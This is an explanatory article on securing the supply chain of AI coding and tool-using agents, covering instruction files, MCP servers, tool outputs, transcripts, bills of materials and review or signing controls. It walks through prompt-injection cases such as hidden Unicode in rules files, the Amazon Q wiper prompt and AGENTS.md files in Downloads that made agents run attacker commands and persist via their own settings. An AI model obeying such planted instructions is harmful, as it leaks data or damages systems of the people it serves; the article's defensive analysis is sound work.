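# Securing the software supply chain of AI agents: prompts, tool outputs, transcripts and connection protocols

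## What an agent adds to the software supply chain

The software supply chain is everything made by other people, and every step in producing the software, that shapes what it does. Programmers write only a small part of what they ship. A typical application loads libraries written by strangers, which load other libraries, and tools the programmer never inspected build all of this into the file that runs. Someone who tampers with one of these parts reaches every system that uses it.

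An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, search the web, run commands and act over many steps. Agents are software, so they have the ordinary supply chain, but they also have a second one made largely of text. An agent's actions depend on the prompts its maker wrote, instruction files in the folder where it works, outside services' descriptions of themselves, the web pages and e-mails it fetches, and stored records of its earlier work. All of this goes into the context, which is the full text the model receives at a given step. Other people write much of this text, and an attacker can tamper with it upstream, just as with a software library.

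### The ordinary chain and its protections

The usual terms come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification. Source is what people wrote or reviewed directly, such as a commit in a code repository. A dependency is a finished package used to make another package. The build is the process that turns sources and dependencies into something that runs. Distribution is the channel through which others get the result, usually a public registry such as npm for JavaScript.

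Attackers have targeted each of these links. In the SolarWinds case, they compromised the build platform so that it added malicious behaviour to every build. Intruders on the PHP project's own server added two malicious commits to the source. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location from which users downloaded Codecov's files. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled an innocuous dependency of a popular package and published a version that did not match its source.

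Software supply chains rely on a few standard protections. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte changes, and pinning means fixing a component to one exact version, usually by its hash. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where, when and from what source an artifact was made. A bill of materials is a nested, machine-readable list of the components in a system. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from thirteen other countries, now includes each component's hash among the minimum fields.

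These measures can establish that the delivered artifact is the one someone built and perhaps reviewed, but not that the maker was honest or competent. SLSA explicitly excludes both questions from its scope.

### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, assembles the model's input. In the paper's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, and Codex puts a good deal of other text ahead of that request.

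| Piece, in the order the model receives it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI, on its server |
| Tool descriptions | OpenAI for the built-in tools; outside developers for tools the user has added |
| Base instructions for the model | OpenAI, or the author of a replacement file that the user's settings name |
| Permission rules for the built-in shell tool | OpenAI's template, with values from the user's settings |
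| Developer instructions (optional) | Anyone who can edit the user's settings file |
| User instructions from several sources | The user, a colleague, or anyone who has got a change into the repository |
| Current folder and type of shell | Codex, from the state of the machine |
| The request itself | The user |

A tool description gives the model a tool's name, explanation and input format. Users mostly add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Agents use it to discover and call tools and data sources. The agent connects to an MCP server, which may be a small program on the same computer or a remote service run by a company the user has never dealt with.

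ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that Codex's user instructions include the contents of any AGENTS.md files in the repository. AGENTS.md is an instruction file, a text file that a coding agent loads automatically as guidance (CLAUDE.md is another). It holds project notes such as coding conventions and which test commands to run. Codex gives every message a role label, and the labels rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. User instructions carry the user label, so a line that a stranger got into an AGENTS.md file has the same nominal authority as a sentence the user types.

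The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. For the diagram, it first requests a call to read the README. Codex runs the command, appends the tool output to the context, and queries the model again with the full context. The context now contains text written by the README's author, and other calls can add text from whoever wrote a search result, an error log or a code comment. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt normally contains the entire previous one.

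Codex sends the conversation history with each new user message. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, this replacement was a summary written by the model. It now includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read, which preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. Something that entered at the third step may therefore still have an effect, in condensed form, long after the original words are gone. The stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs is called its transcript, or its journal when the system replays it to resume work.

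Bolin also notes that the sandbox, which limits the files and network a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change its list of tools mid-conversation. Bolin raises this as a caching problem, but it also means that a component can change after the user has looked at it and started work.

Agents also load packaged material. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task. A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, commands, scripts or MCP server settings. *AgentFlow* (2026), which analyses the source code of agent programs, uses the term "agent supply chain" for third-party tools, MCP servers and skills that agents can find, install, configure and invoke while they run.

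### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate has hidden text in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the system, because the system itself fetches the text and passes it to the model.

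Mixing data with commands is an old mistake. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the programmer fix in advance which part is the command, so the database engine can never interpret the rest as one.

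Such a cure can't be applied to a language model, because the model takes in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and predicts the next one. As David C puts it, inside the model there are no data and no instructions, only the next token. The role labels are also tokens in that stream. Developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, which helps, but the result is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces.

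*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how weak that tendency can be. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role label enclosed a passage. The training passages were identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only from the label's effect. The researchers then put real user messages under the label for tool output. On four open-weight models, the classifiers still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. The models were inferring who was speaking from how the text was written.

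Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time where the internal "user" signal was weakest and 70% of the time where it was strongest. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work, so these rates do not transfer to the best current models. The explanation may well apply to them, though, since they also receive instructions and data in one stream.

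David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that designers should treat the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse. Designers can still limit what a confused deputy can do by following the principle of least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs.

Recorded harm is still modest. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) noted how few incidents there were. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement rather than measured damage.

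### Dependencies chosen while the agent runs

A model's inability to reliably separate data from instructions is a bigger supply-chain problem because nobody can check all the material an agent will use beforehand. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents at run time and defences against them. Conventional software depends on libraries and binaries. Developers declare these dependencies, and the build tools resolve each name to a particular file before deployment, which produces a finite list from identifiable vendors. An agent also depends on documents, data sources, web services and tools, which it selects during the run according to what seems relevant to the task. Its list of dependencies is therefore open-ended, and its suppliers include anyone who wrote the material it finds.

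One example is an agent that books corporate travel. It has to find a flight to a conference in Berlin and a nearby hotel, so it searches the web for hotels. A blog claims that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside service, and the agent downloads and runs a software library that the blog recommends. Nobody who deployed the agent had heard of the blog, the service or the library, but all three shaped what it did. If the blogger was an attacker, they influenced the agent without touching the company's code, model or servers.

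Like agents, many ordinary software projects have dependencies that are not fixed beforehand, because they request the latest compatible version of a library and the registry's contents at installation determine which one they get. Many of an agent's dependencies can also be listed in advance, including its instruction files, connected servers and installed skills. *AgentFlow* derives such an inventory from a program's source code. But no inventory can list the content that later arrives through these channels, which is most of the input to an agent that browses the web or reads incoming mail.

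Agents also create loops in the supply chain. SLSA models a supply chain as a directed acyclic graph, in which nothing flows back from product to source, but an agent may edit a wiki page or commit code that another agent later retrieves as input. Yang and colleagues describe a "viral agent loop", in which planted text leads one agent to copy that text where a second agent will read it. The text can spread without any flaw in the code, provided the agents follow instructions and have permission to write. Yang and colleagues cite Morris II, a research demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025), in which e-mail agents spread such text using their ordinary ability to send mail.

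An agent's own memory creates a shorter loop, in which what the agent stores in one session affects later ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves a document in a routine web search, which corrupts its long-term memory. Weeks later, the false entry influences an unrelated session, with no anomaly visible on either day. Deleting the original document at that point would not remove the false entry from the agent's memory.

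### Four new kinds of component

The parts that an agent adds to the chain sort into four kinds, each open to its own form of corruption:

- Prompts and instruction files, including the written part of a skill. Someone with access to the repository or the publisher's account changes a line, and every agent that loads the file takes the new line as guidance.
- Tools and servers, including those that come in plugins. The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's credentials, alters the code or merely the description that the model receives.
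- Tool outputs. Anyone who can write to a page, ticket or mailbox that the agent will consult can plant instructions there.
- Transcripts. Someone edits the stored record, or planted text from an earlier step stays in it, and the agent resumes from a false past.

OWASP (2025) included a separate entry for Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in its first list for agents. It cited an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as an example of how easily attackers can poison components at run time.

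These components are like software libraries, up to a point. Strangers publish many of them, and users install them without reading them. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, advise developers to vet MCP servers and rules files (a common name for instruction files) exactly as they would a library or framework. Existing protections also work, at least for anything that comes as a file. SLSA defines an artifact as any unchanging block of data, and a hash works as well on English text as on a program.

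*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of security mistakes made by tool server developers, points out that a tool server is more than an installed package because its tool names, descriptions and input formats directly affect what the agent plans to do. A library function generally does nothing until code calls it, whereas a tool description is in the context from the first step and can influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool.

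The comparison with code fails outright because text has no fixed effect. A program run on the same machine with the same input does almost the same thing each time, but an instruction's effect depends on the model that reads it. Ye and colleagues planted a command in a web page and had agents with access to a file of secrets summarise the page. The attack succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts with most of the models, but in 26% with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. A reviewer who had tested the page on one of the more resistant models could have passed it as harmless in good faith. Pinning the text is therefore not enough. If the operator switches models, or the provider updates the model behind an unchanged name, a file with the same hash can have a different effect, and the earlier review no longer covers it.

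## Listing everything the agent loads

A team can notice a swapped model or an edited prompt only if it recorded what it was running before. For each component, the record should list its owner, source, version or hash, last review date, who can change it and what it can access.

The source has to be an exact address and publisher, because names are easy to imitate. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that agents often cannot specify which of two tools with the same name they mean, so they can end up using an outsider's tool instead of a trusted one.

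The team has no file to hash for a remote server, but it can hash the tool descriptions and input formats that the server sends. *MCP Pitfall Lab* recommends recording these in any case, along with the parameters that could do damage and any approval step. The operator can still change what a tool does without changing its description, and the hash won't detect that.

People other than a component's owner can usually change it. Anyone who can merge into the repository can change the instruction file, and a remote server's operator can change the server. The NSA notes that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or data access without further approval. Under access, the team should record what the component's credentials permit, regardless of what its description says. For example, users of GitHub's MCP server grant it blanket access to act for them, so its tools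 may be able to read and write in all their repositories, including private ones. Alongside the review date, the team should record which model the reviewer tested the text on, because another model may respond to it differently.

Researchers have proposed more formal versions of this record. Chu sketches an "Agent Bill of Materials" with fields for model weights, system prompts and the agent's initial memory. It also records each MCP server's name, version, hash, permissions and signature. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a similar document for skills that also lists each skill's dependencies, trust score and known vulnerabilities. Software can fill in most of these fields, but people have to supply the owner and the review date.

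### What the standard formats can express

Most bills of materials use either CycloneDX, from OWASP, or SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which can describe services as well as software and machine learning models. A team can therefore list an MCP server as a service and an instruction file as a component with a hash. The team can also add custom properties, but other people's tools won't be able to interpret them.

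OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, gives little help with agents. It covers models, datasets and training in detail, but it mentions agents and their protocols only in passing and has no section on tools, skills or MCP servers. The guide includes prompt templates, but the entry in its example names only the standard layout that the model uses to mark turns in a conversation, and omits the instructions that fill that layout.

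OWASP has also started a bill of materials for agents. Its *AgBOM with CycloneDX* shows an agent listed as a service with its own version number. OWASP marks the specification as a work in progress and has not yet settled how it would extend SPDX. SPDX 3.0 can describe AI models and datasets, and *AgentFlow* counts it among the formats that mainly list packages, models and datasets.

Official guidance has about the same limits. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, in seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements include a hash for each model and dataset, but no separate field for prompts, instruction files, skills or MCP servers. A team could list an MCP server under infrastructure software, where one of the examples is "tools used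 by the AI system", or mention it in the data flow field, which covers the interfaces of external services.

The group also considered a field for how much a system decides on its own. It accepted that this could help people judge the impact of a compromise, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The omission is serious for agents, because an issue-tracker server that can only read and one that can also delete may have the same name, publisher and version. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) argues that agents lack an inventory of what the system may do, and proposes one to go alongside the existing formats.

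CycloneDX 2.0 would standardize such a record. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, a "declared behavior" entry will list what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve, and an "observed behavior" entry will record what the system did. The project planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December.

### Finding what nobody listed

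The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the general minimum elements CISA and its partners issued in July 2026 also apply to AI software and to software delivered as a service. The elements raise the number of data fields from seven to 17 but create no new legal duty. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* identifies their main weakness in its headline. A bill of materials can have every field filled in and still leave out a server that somebody installed last week.

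Agents make such gaps more likely because they load components while running. OWASP addresses this in ASI04, its entry on agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. According to *OWASP ASI04*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells agent inventories, the entry covers models from registries, tools that arrive over MCP, other agents, and prompts from outside sources. The attack patterns include hidden instructions in prompt templates and tool descriptions, look-alike service names, and false entries that an attacker has planted in reference material. Tampered registries can also serve manifests that look properly signed.

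A list of names and versions would miss most of these. A look-alike tool, for example, also has a name and version. A signature proves little if the attacker controls the registry used to verify it. The defences in PointGuard AI's summary therefore go beyond listing to include signed provenance, lists of approved components, checks on new dependencies and a switch that cuts off a compromised part.

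The NSA asks organisations to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they have deployed, with its version, patch history and known security concerns, so that they can quickly see what a newly disclosed vulnerability affects. Some popular servers no longer receive fixes, and an inventory is the easiest way to find out whether anyone still uses one.

The agency also recommends regular network scans, for which several free and commercial tools exist. The scans should look for servers that require no login, have known flaws, run outdated versions, were installed outside the approved process, or have open connections to or from the internet. A server may change its port, so the NSA advises repeating the scans and comparing each report with the one before.

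Network scans miss many local MCP servers because these run as child processes of the agent and exchange messages with it directly, without opening a port. To find them, someone has to read the agents' settings files on each machine.

### Deriving the list from source code

Companies that write their own agents can generate much of the inventory. *AgentFlow*, from July 2026, does this through static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Ordinary static analysis follows calls from one function to another. But an agent program typically gives its framework a list of tools, and the model later selects which ones to use, so the code contains no call to the tools for the analysis to follow.

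The paper illustrates this with two agents that share a stored session. A research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send e-mail through an MCP tool. One setting requires approval for every e-mail. *AgentFlow* turns such settings into a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies. The links show which parts belong together, where control can pass and where information can flow. In this example, the graph contains a path from the web search through both agents and the approval step to the outgoing e-mail.

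To build the graph, the program first recognises 143 constructs from five agent frameworks and traces each name back to its definition. It then links the parts within each agent, and finally the agents to one another through handovers, messages and shared memory. Nobody can predict what the model will choose, so the graph includes every path the agent's code permits, even if the agent never takes it.

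The researchers collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, about 70% of which used LangChain or LangGraph. They compared *AgentFlow* with three existing generators of AI bills of materials on a sample of 100 projects. *AgentFlow* completed 98 and listed 2,295 components with 1,008 links between them. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 components, but these were mostly models and software packages, with no agents, prompts, tools or links. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 links. These figures only measure how much each tool found, and a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate.

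*AgentFlow* also used the links for a security check, looking for paths by which prompt text could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. It found 4,357 such paths in 238 projects, or 4.4% of the total. In 129 of those projects, a path ended in a tool that sends data out.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 of these reports by hand and judged 73 to be real risks. Of the other 27, 25 had a real path, but it led to a fairly low-risk operation, such as a read-only database query or a calculator. They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks the program had missed. That seems good enough for deciding where a person should look first, but an agent with no report may still be unsafe. Half the projects took about 14 seconds or less to analyse, so a company could repeat the check whenever the code changes.

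The current version handles only Python and those five frameworks, and it works less well with custom structures. It also excludes finished products such as Claude Code, so a team using a coding agent has to put together its inventory from settings files and its own knowledge.

### An invented team and its inventory

In this invented example, Ruth, Karim, Jonas and Lena make booking software for sports clubs and share one coding agent. Every night a release job starts the agent, which writes release notes from the issues closed that day. The job then builds the software and publishes it.

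| Component | Owner | Source | Version or hash | Who can change it | Access | Last reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Ruth | Vendor's installer | Program 4.1.2; model by name only | The vendor, through automatic updates | Repository, shell, internet | 2 November |
| Instruction file | Karim | Team's repository | Hash 7c1e… | All four developers | None of its own; guides every session | 16 November |
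| Release-notes skill | Jonas | Copy of a public skill, in the repository | Hash b90d… | All four developers | Runs one script with the agent's permissions | 9 October |
| Issue-tracker server | Ruth | Tracker company, remote | No version; hash of tool descriptions 52fa… | The tracker company, at any time | Reads and writes all the team's projects | 2 November |
| Database server | Karim | Open-source package, run locally | 1.8.0, hash e6b3… | The package's maintainers, whenever the team updates | Reads the test database | 2 November |
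| Nightly release job | Jonas | Team's repository | Hash 03ad… | All four developers | Signing key, package registry | Never |
| Stored transcripts | Nobody | The agent's own sessions | None; they grow daily | Anyone with a login on the build machine | None of their own; the agent reads them when it resumes work | Never |

Filling in the table already shows the team some problems to fix. Nobody has reviewed the release job, although it holds the key that customers' machines trust. The transcripts have no owner, and more people can edit them than can edit the code. The coding agent updates itself, so the version number in the table may be out of date by tomorrow.

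One problem is hard to see in the table because the relevant facts are in different rows. Customers can open issues in the tracker, and the nightly session reads those issues inside a job that can publish software. A stranger's text can therefore reach a session with access to the signing key, even though each row looks reasonable on its own. The links in *AgentFlow*'s graphs capture this kind of connection. The team can record it by hand by adding a column that lists which sessions load each component.

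### Material the agent meets only during a run

Suppose the agent reads a customer's closed issue and follows a link in it to a forum thread that recommends a different library for handling dates. As with the hotel blog in the earlier travel example, the team couldn't have listed any of this beforehand.

mohannadcse, in *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain*, proposes a "Context Bill of Materials" for this, which would track dependencies as the agent loads them. A log of each run can help the team trace a compromise later, but it can't approve a page that nobody has seen yet. What the team can write down beforehand is where each kind of session may read and what it may do.

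| Session | May read | May do alone | Needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at work | Repository, issue tracker, test database, listed documentation sites | Edit files on a separate branch, run tests | Install a package, write to the tracker, merge a change |
| Nightly release job | Repository, titles of closed issues | Write the release notes | Nothing, because nobody is there to ask; any other request fails |

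Under these rules the nightly agent would never open the forum thread. It would still read titles that customers wrote, one of which could contain a planted instruction. Even then, the agent could do little worse than spoil the release notes. This limit holds only if the release job keeps the signing key in a separate step that the agent can't reach.

The rules also need something outside the model to enforce them, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may ignore a rule in its prompt. For network access, the NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that filters connections by specific address and access method. The team would set the proxy to let developers' sessions reach the documentation sites and the nightly job reach only the addresses it needs.

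## Reviewing prompts and instruction files as code

In the hypothetical team's inventory, all four developers can change the instruction file, and any change affects every later session. Few teams would let every developer change a release script so freely. An instruction file needs the same protection, but the team must first know which files the agent reads.

### Where standing instructions come from

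An agent loads the vendor's system prompt first, then the instruction files and settings in the user's home folder, which apply to every project, and then those in the project itself. Some products also let an administrator add instructions for a whole machine. Kapernikov's *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* (2026) describes the levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent: a personal CLAUDE.md, one in the repository's root folder, and others in subfolders that load only when the agent works there. Codex reads the user's own file, then the files from the repository's root down to the current folder.

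Vendors change the rules for which instruction files their agents load. In March 2026 Claude Code did not load AGENTS.md files on its own. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), since September it has loaded them where there is no CLAUDE.md, looking in the current folder and every folder above it. An AGENTS.md that Claude Code ignored in March may now steer its sessions, even if nobody has edited the file.

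| Source | When it applies | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and built-in instructions | Every session | The vendor, or an intruder in the vendor's release process |
| Files and settings in the home folder | Every session, in any project | The user and any program running under the user's account, sometimes including the agent |
| Instruction files in a repository | Sessions in that repository | Anyone whose change gets merged, the maker of the project's template, or an installed package that writes files |
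| Instruction files in the Downloads folder | Sessions started there; in Claude Code, also in its subfolders | Possibly any website the user visits |

The consultancy Vstorm publishes a project template with more than 830,000 downloads. *How Vstorm Put AGENTS.md Into Every AI Agent-Ready Project It Ships* (Kozelski, 2026) explains that each new project made from the template now starts with an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. This saves developers work, but a bad line in the template would reach every project made from it afterwards.

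Ordinary documentation can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which agents used a README to set up a project. Malicious steps disguised as normal setup made them send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. An instruction file is a better place to hide such steps because it loads in every session. According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), the file's content also survives when the agent condenses a long conversation.

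### Hidden text in shared rules files

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) shows how a reviewer can approve an instruction without seeing it. Karliner works at Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. Pillar used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a rules file that otherwise contained harmless advice on writing web pages.

The researchers then asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page. The page it produced loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and Cursor's reply to the developer did not mention the script. The researchers demonstrated the same attack in GitHub Copilot. The hidden characters were also invisible in GitHub's review screen, where maintainers of shared rules collections approve contributions. Pillar showed that the attack was possible, but gave no success rate and reported no victims.

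Cursor replied in March 2025 that users were responsible for the risk, and repeated this after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub also said that users must review Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May it began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

### A planted prompt in an official release

The Amazon Q case began inside the vendor's own release process for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), version 1.84.0 then shipped on 17 July with a planted prompt designed to make the agent delete data. Users had installed the extension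 more than 964,000 times across all versions.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an overly permissive access token in the build configuration. The intruder used the token to commit malicious code to the repository, which the release process then included automatically. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running. It replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0 without the code.

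In the first version of the bulletin, on 23 July, AWS described an attempted modification that had not affected any end users. By 25 July AWS had revised it to say that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. The intruder may never have meant to do damage. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that the prompt was supposedly a warning about weak security. Luck or the intruder's restraint protected users of 1.84.0, because the release process had already let the prompt through.

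### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes an attack that required no access to a repository. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody could find out how it got there.

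A website could put an AGENTS.md file in a visitor's Downloads folder. Forever built a page that saves a file there with a chosen name and content. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without requiring approval, though they show a notification, while Brave required approval first. Forever's claim that the file arrives "silently" is therefore a little too strong, at least when someone is watching the screen.

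Forever then tested both leading coding agents.

| Agent | Instruction file | Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The attacker's own, from the customer's machine | Ran the attacker's command | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | Written by Forever | Redirected its traffic, with the user's login token, to Forever's server | About half |
| Claude Code | Written by Forever | Ran Forever's code in the same session | About a fifth |

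These rates aren't a fair comparison of the two agents, because the files and goals differed. Most of the Codex runs used a harmless program instead of the malware, and Forever ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. KIberblick gives the percentages without the number of attempts and points out that nobody has checked them independently.

On Codex, the damage outlasted the session because a file in one folder led the agent to add an entry to its own settings in the user's home folder. Every later session would load that entry, whatever the project.

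Forever says about half its customers run agents in Downloads. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had commented by 27 October, according to KIberblick. Forever argues that the two companies have nothing to patch because the agents worked as intended. That seems too generous, since reading instructions from any folder where a session starts is a design choice. A vendor could exclude Downloads by default or require the user to approve the folder.

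### Owners, reviewers and invisible characters

The simplest control is to give each instruction file a named owner and block any change until the owner, or a second person if the owner wrote it, has approved it. GitHub and similar services can enforce this for chosen files. The rule has to cover prompts, agent settings and templates as well as AGENTS.md. It also has to cover the file that lists the owners, because otherwise a contributor could edit that file to remove the rule. The rule has to apply to automated accounts too. The Amazon Q intruder's token could commit directly to the repository, so a review rule that the token could bypass would not have helped.

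Reviewing these files as code probably adds little work. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports a median of 0.4 changes per month, or about five a year, across 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories. Developers had not changed 58% of the files since first committing them, partly because the files were young, with a median age of four months. Still, the review of the first version matters most, because for many files it may be the only one.

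An owner also has to see the whole text. GitHub (2025) advises reviewers who get its warning to open the file in an editor that displays hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check whether the characters are needed. A team can also have an automatic check reject hidden characters. Some are legitimate, for example in combined emoji and in Persian text, so the check needs exceptions and will sometimes hold up a harmless change. That is a minor inconvenience for an English instruction file. But the check only finds hidden text, so it would have missed the instruction in the Downloads file, which was visible to anyone who read to the end.

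### Limiting where instructions load from

Review protects the repository but not the other folders on a developer's machine. KIberblick advises starting agents only in the root folder of a project you know, never in Downloads or the home folder, and creating an empty folder for quick jobs. This is free, but everyone has to remember to do it. A company could instead start its agents through a small program that refuses any folder not on an approved list. Developers would then have to register each new project, and some would look for a way around the check.

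A list of trusted folders also depends on what people choose to trust. Google Cloud described a malicious settings file in what looked like a coding challenge. Opening the project folder in an editor was enough to trigger it, and security scanners missed the file for several days after someone first submitted it for analysis. A job applicant who downloaded the challenge would have had good reason to approve the folder.

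Files can also change after review. For example, a package may write its own AGENTS.md during installation. NVIDIA recommends protecting that file's integrity with security software on the machine, watching for unexpected changes and pinning package versions. The Downloads tests also suggest preventing the agent from writing to its own settings. The user would then have to add tool servers by hand, but a planted instruction could no longer become permanent this way.

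### One signed release

If an agent's prompt, instruction files, tools, permissions and model can each change separately, a team may test a new prompt with the old permissions and then run it with different ones. The team can avoid this by putting all five into one numbered release, testing them together and signing the release. The agent then loads its configuration only from a release with a valid signature.

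For the invented team's nightly job, the release would contain:

- the system prompt and the team's instruction file
- the release-notes skill and its script
- the list of permitted tools, with the hash of each description
- the permission settings, including the rule that the agent reads only the titles of issues
- the exact model version, if the vendor offers one

Karim could no longer fix a clumsy sentence in the instruction file at six in the evening and have the change take effect that night. It would need a reviewer, a test run and a new release. The team would also need a quick way to return to the previous release, and developers would lose some freedom to adapt the agent to their own habits. The extra work and lost freedom seem justified for an unattended job that can publish software. For a developer who watches the agent and approves each risky step, a reviewed file in the repository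 may be enough.

A signature only protects against tampering after signing. Amazon's release process automatically shipped whatever was in the repository, and a process that signs files the same way will give a planted prompt a valid signature. So a person should approve the exact contents before they are signed.

### A control plane for agent configuration

Madatha built Rel(AI)Build, a system that combines several of these controls. It keeps approved agent definitions in a central registry and converts each one into the formats of seven coding tools. All of its checks are ordinary code because, Madatha reasons, an unpredictable model is poorly suited to checking another one.

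When a developer installs a definition, the system recomputes its hash and stops if the result differs from the registry's. It also searches the text for passwords and keys. Every agent belongs to one of five permission tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, and the installation fails if a definition lists a tool above its tier. In at least Claude Code and Cursor, the system checks the agent's commands as it runs against a blocklist drawn from known supply-chain attacks. Codex and several other tools do little or nothing to enforce the permissions a definition declares. For larger tasks, the system also requires a person's approval at set stages, and it stops the agent after three failed attempts to repair its own code.

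The lockfile and audit log are weaker than the hash check. The lockfile lists what the developer has installed, and a keyed hash protects it, but by default any program running under the same user account can read the key and forge the hash. Madatha therefore claims protection only against accidents and hopes to add proper signatures later. The paper also describes the audit log as hash-chained, which means each entry's hash covers the previous entry, so a missing line is noticeable. But the paper's verification routine checks each line separately, so it would miss a deleted line, and an intruder who rewrote a line could compute a new hash for it.

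Madatha tested the system on 237 agent definitions, all of which converted without errors. It caught all 45 deliberate violations: ten altered files, 15 agents with excessive permissions and 20 dangerous commands or paths. As Madatha says, this shows only that the detectors catch what they were built to catch. One trial on a real programming task found a requirement with no recorded test, but no one has yet measured whether the system prevents attacks or how much it slows developers down.

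The paper surveys 10,008 public repositories to show that such a system is needed. Its headline finding is that agent configurations are shared between projects without any record, because 10.1% of the files examined were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. But about 80% of the files examined were GitHub Actions workflows, which are scripts for building and testing software, so the figure doesn't measure how often people copy agent instructions. The survey does separate the two for permissions, which fewer than 1% of agent files declared, compared with 33% of workflows. Madatha calls this result indicative, since it rests on only 31 files and an unreliable search method.

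These measures don't protect a developer who opens someone else's repository. The hash check covers definitions from the registry, not the AGENTS.md in that repository. Madatha advises against running agents with shell access in unreviewed third-party projects, and similar advice applies to the Downloads folder.

### What a reviewer cannot predict

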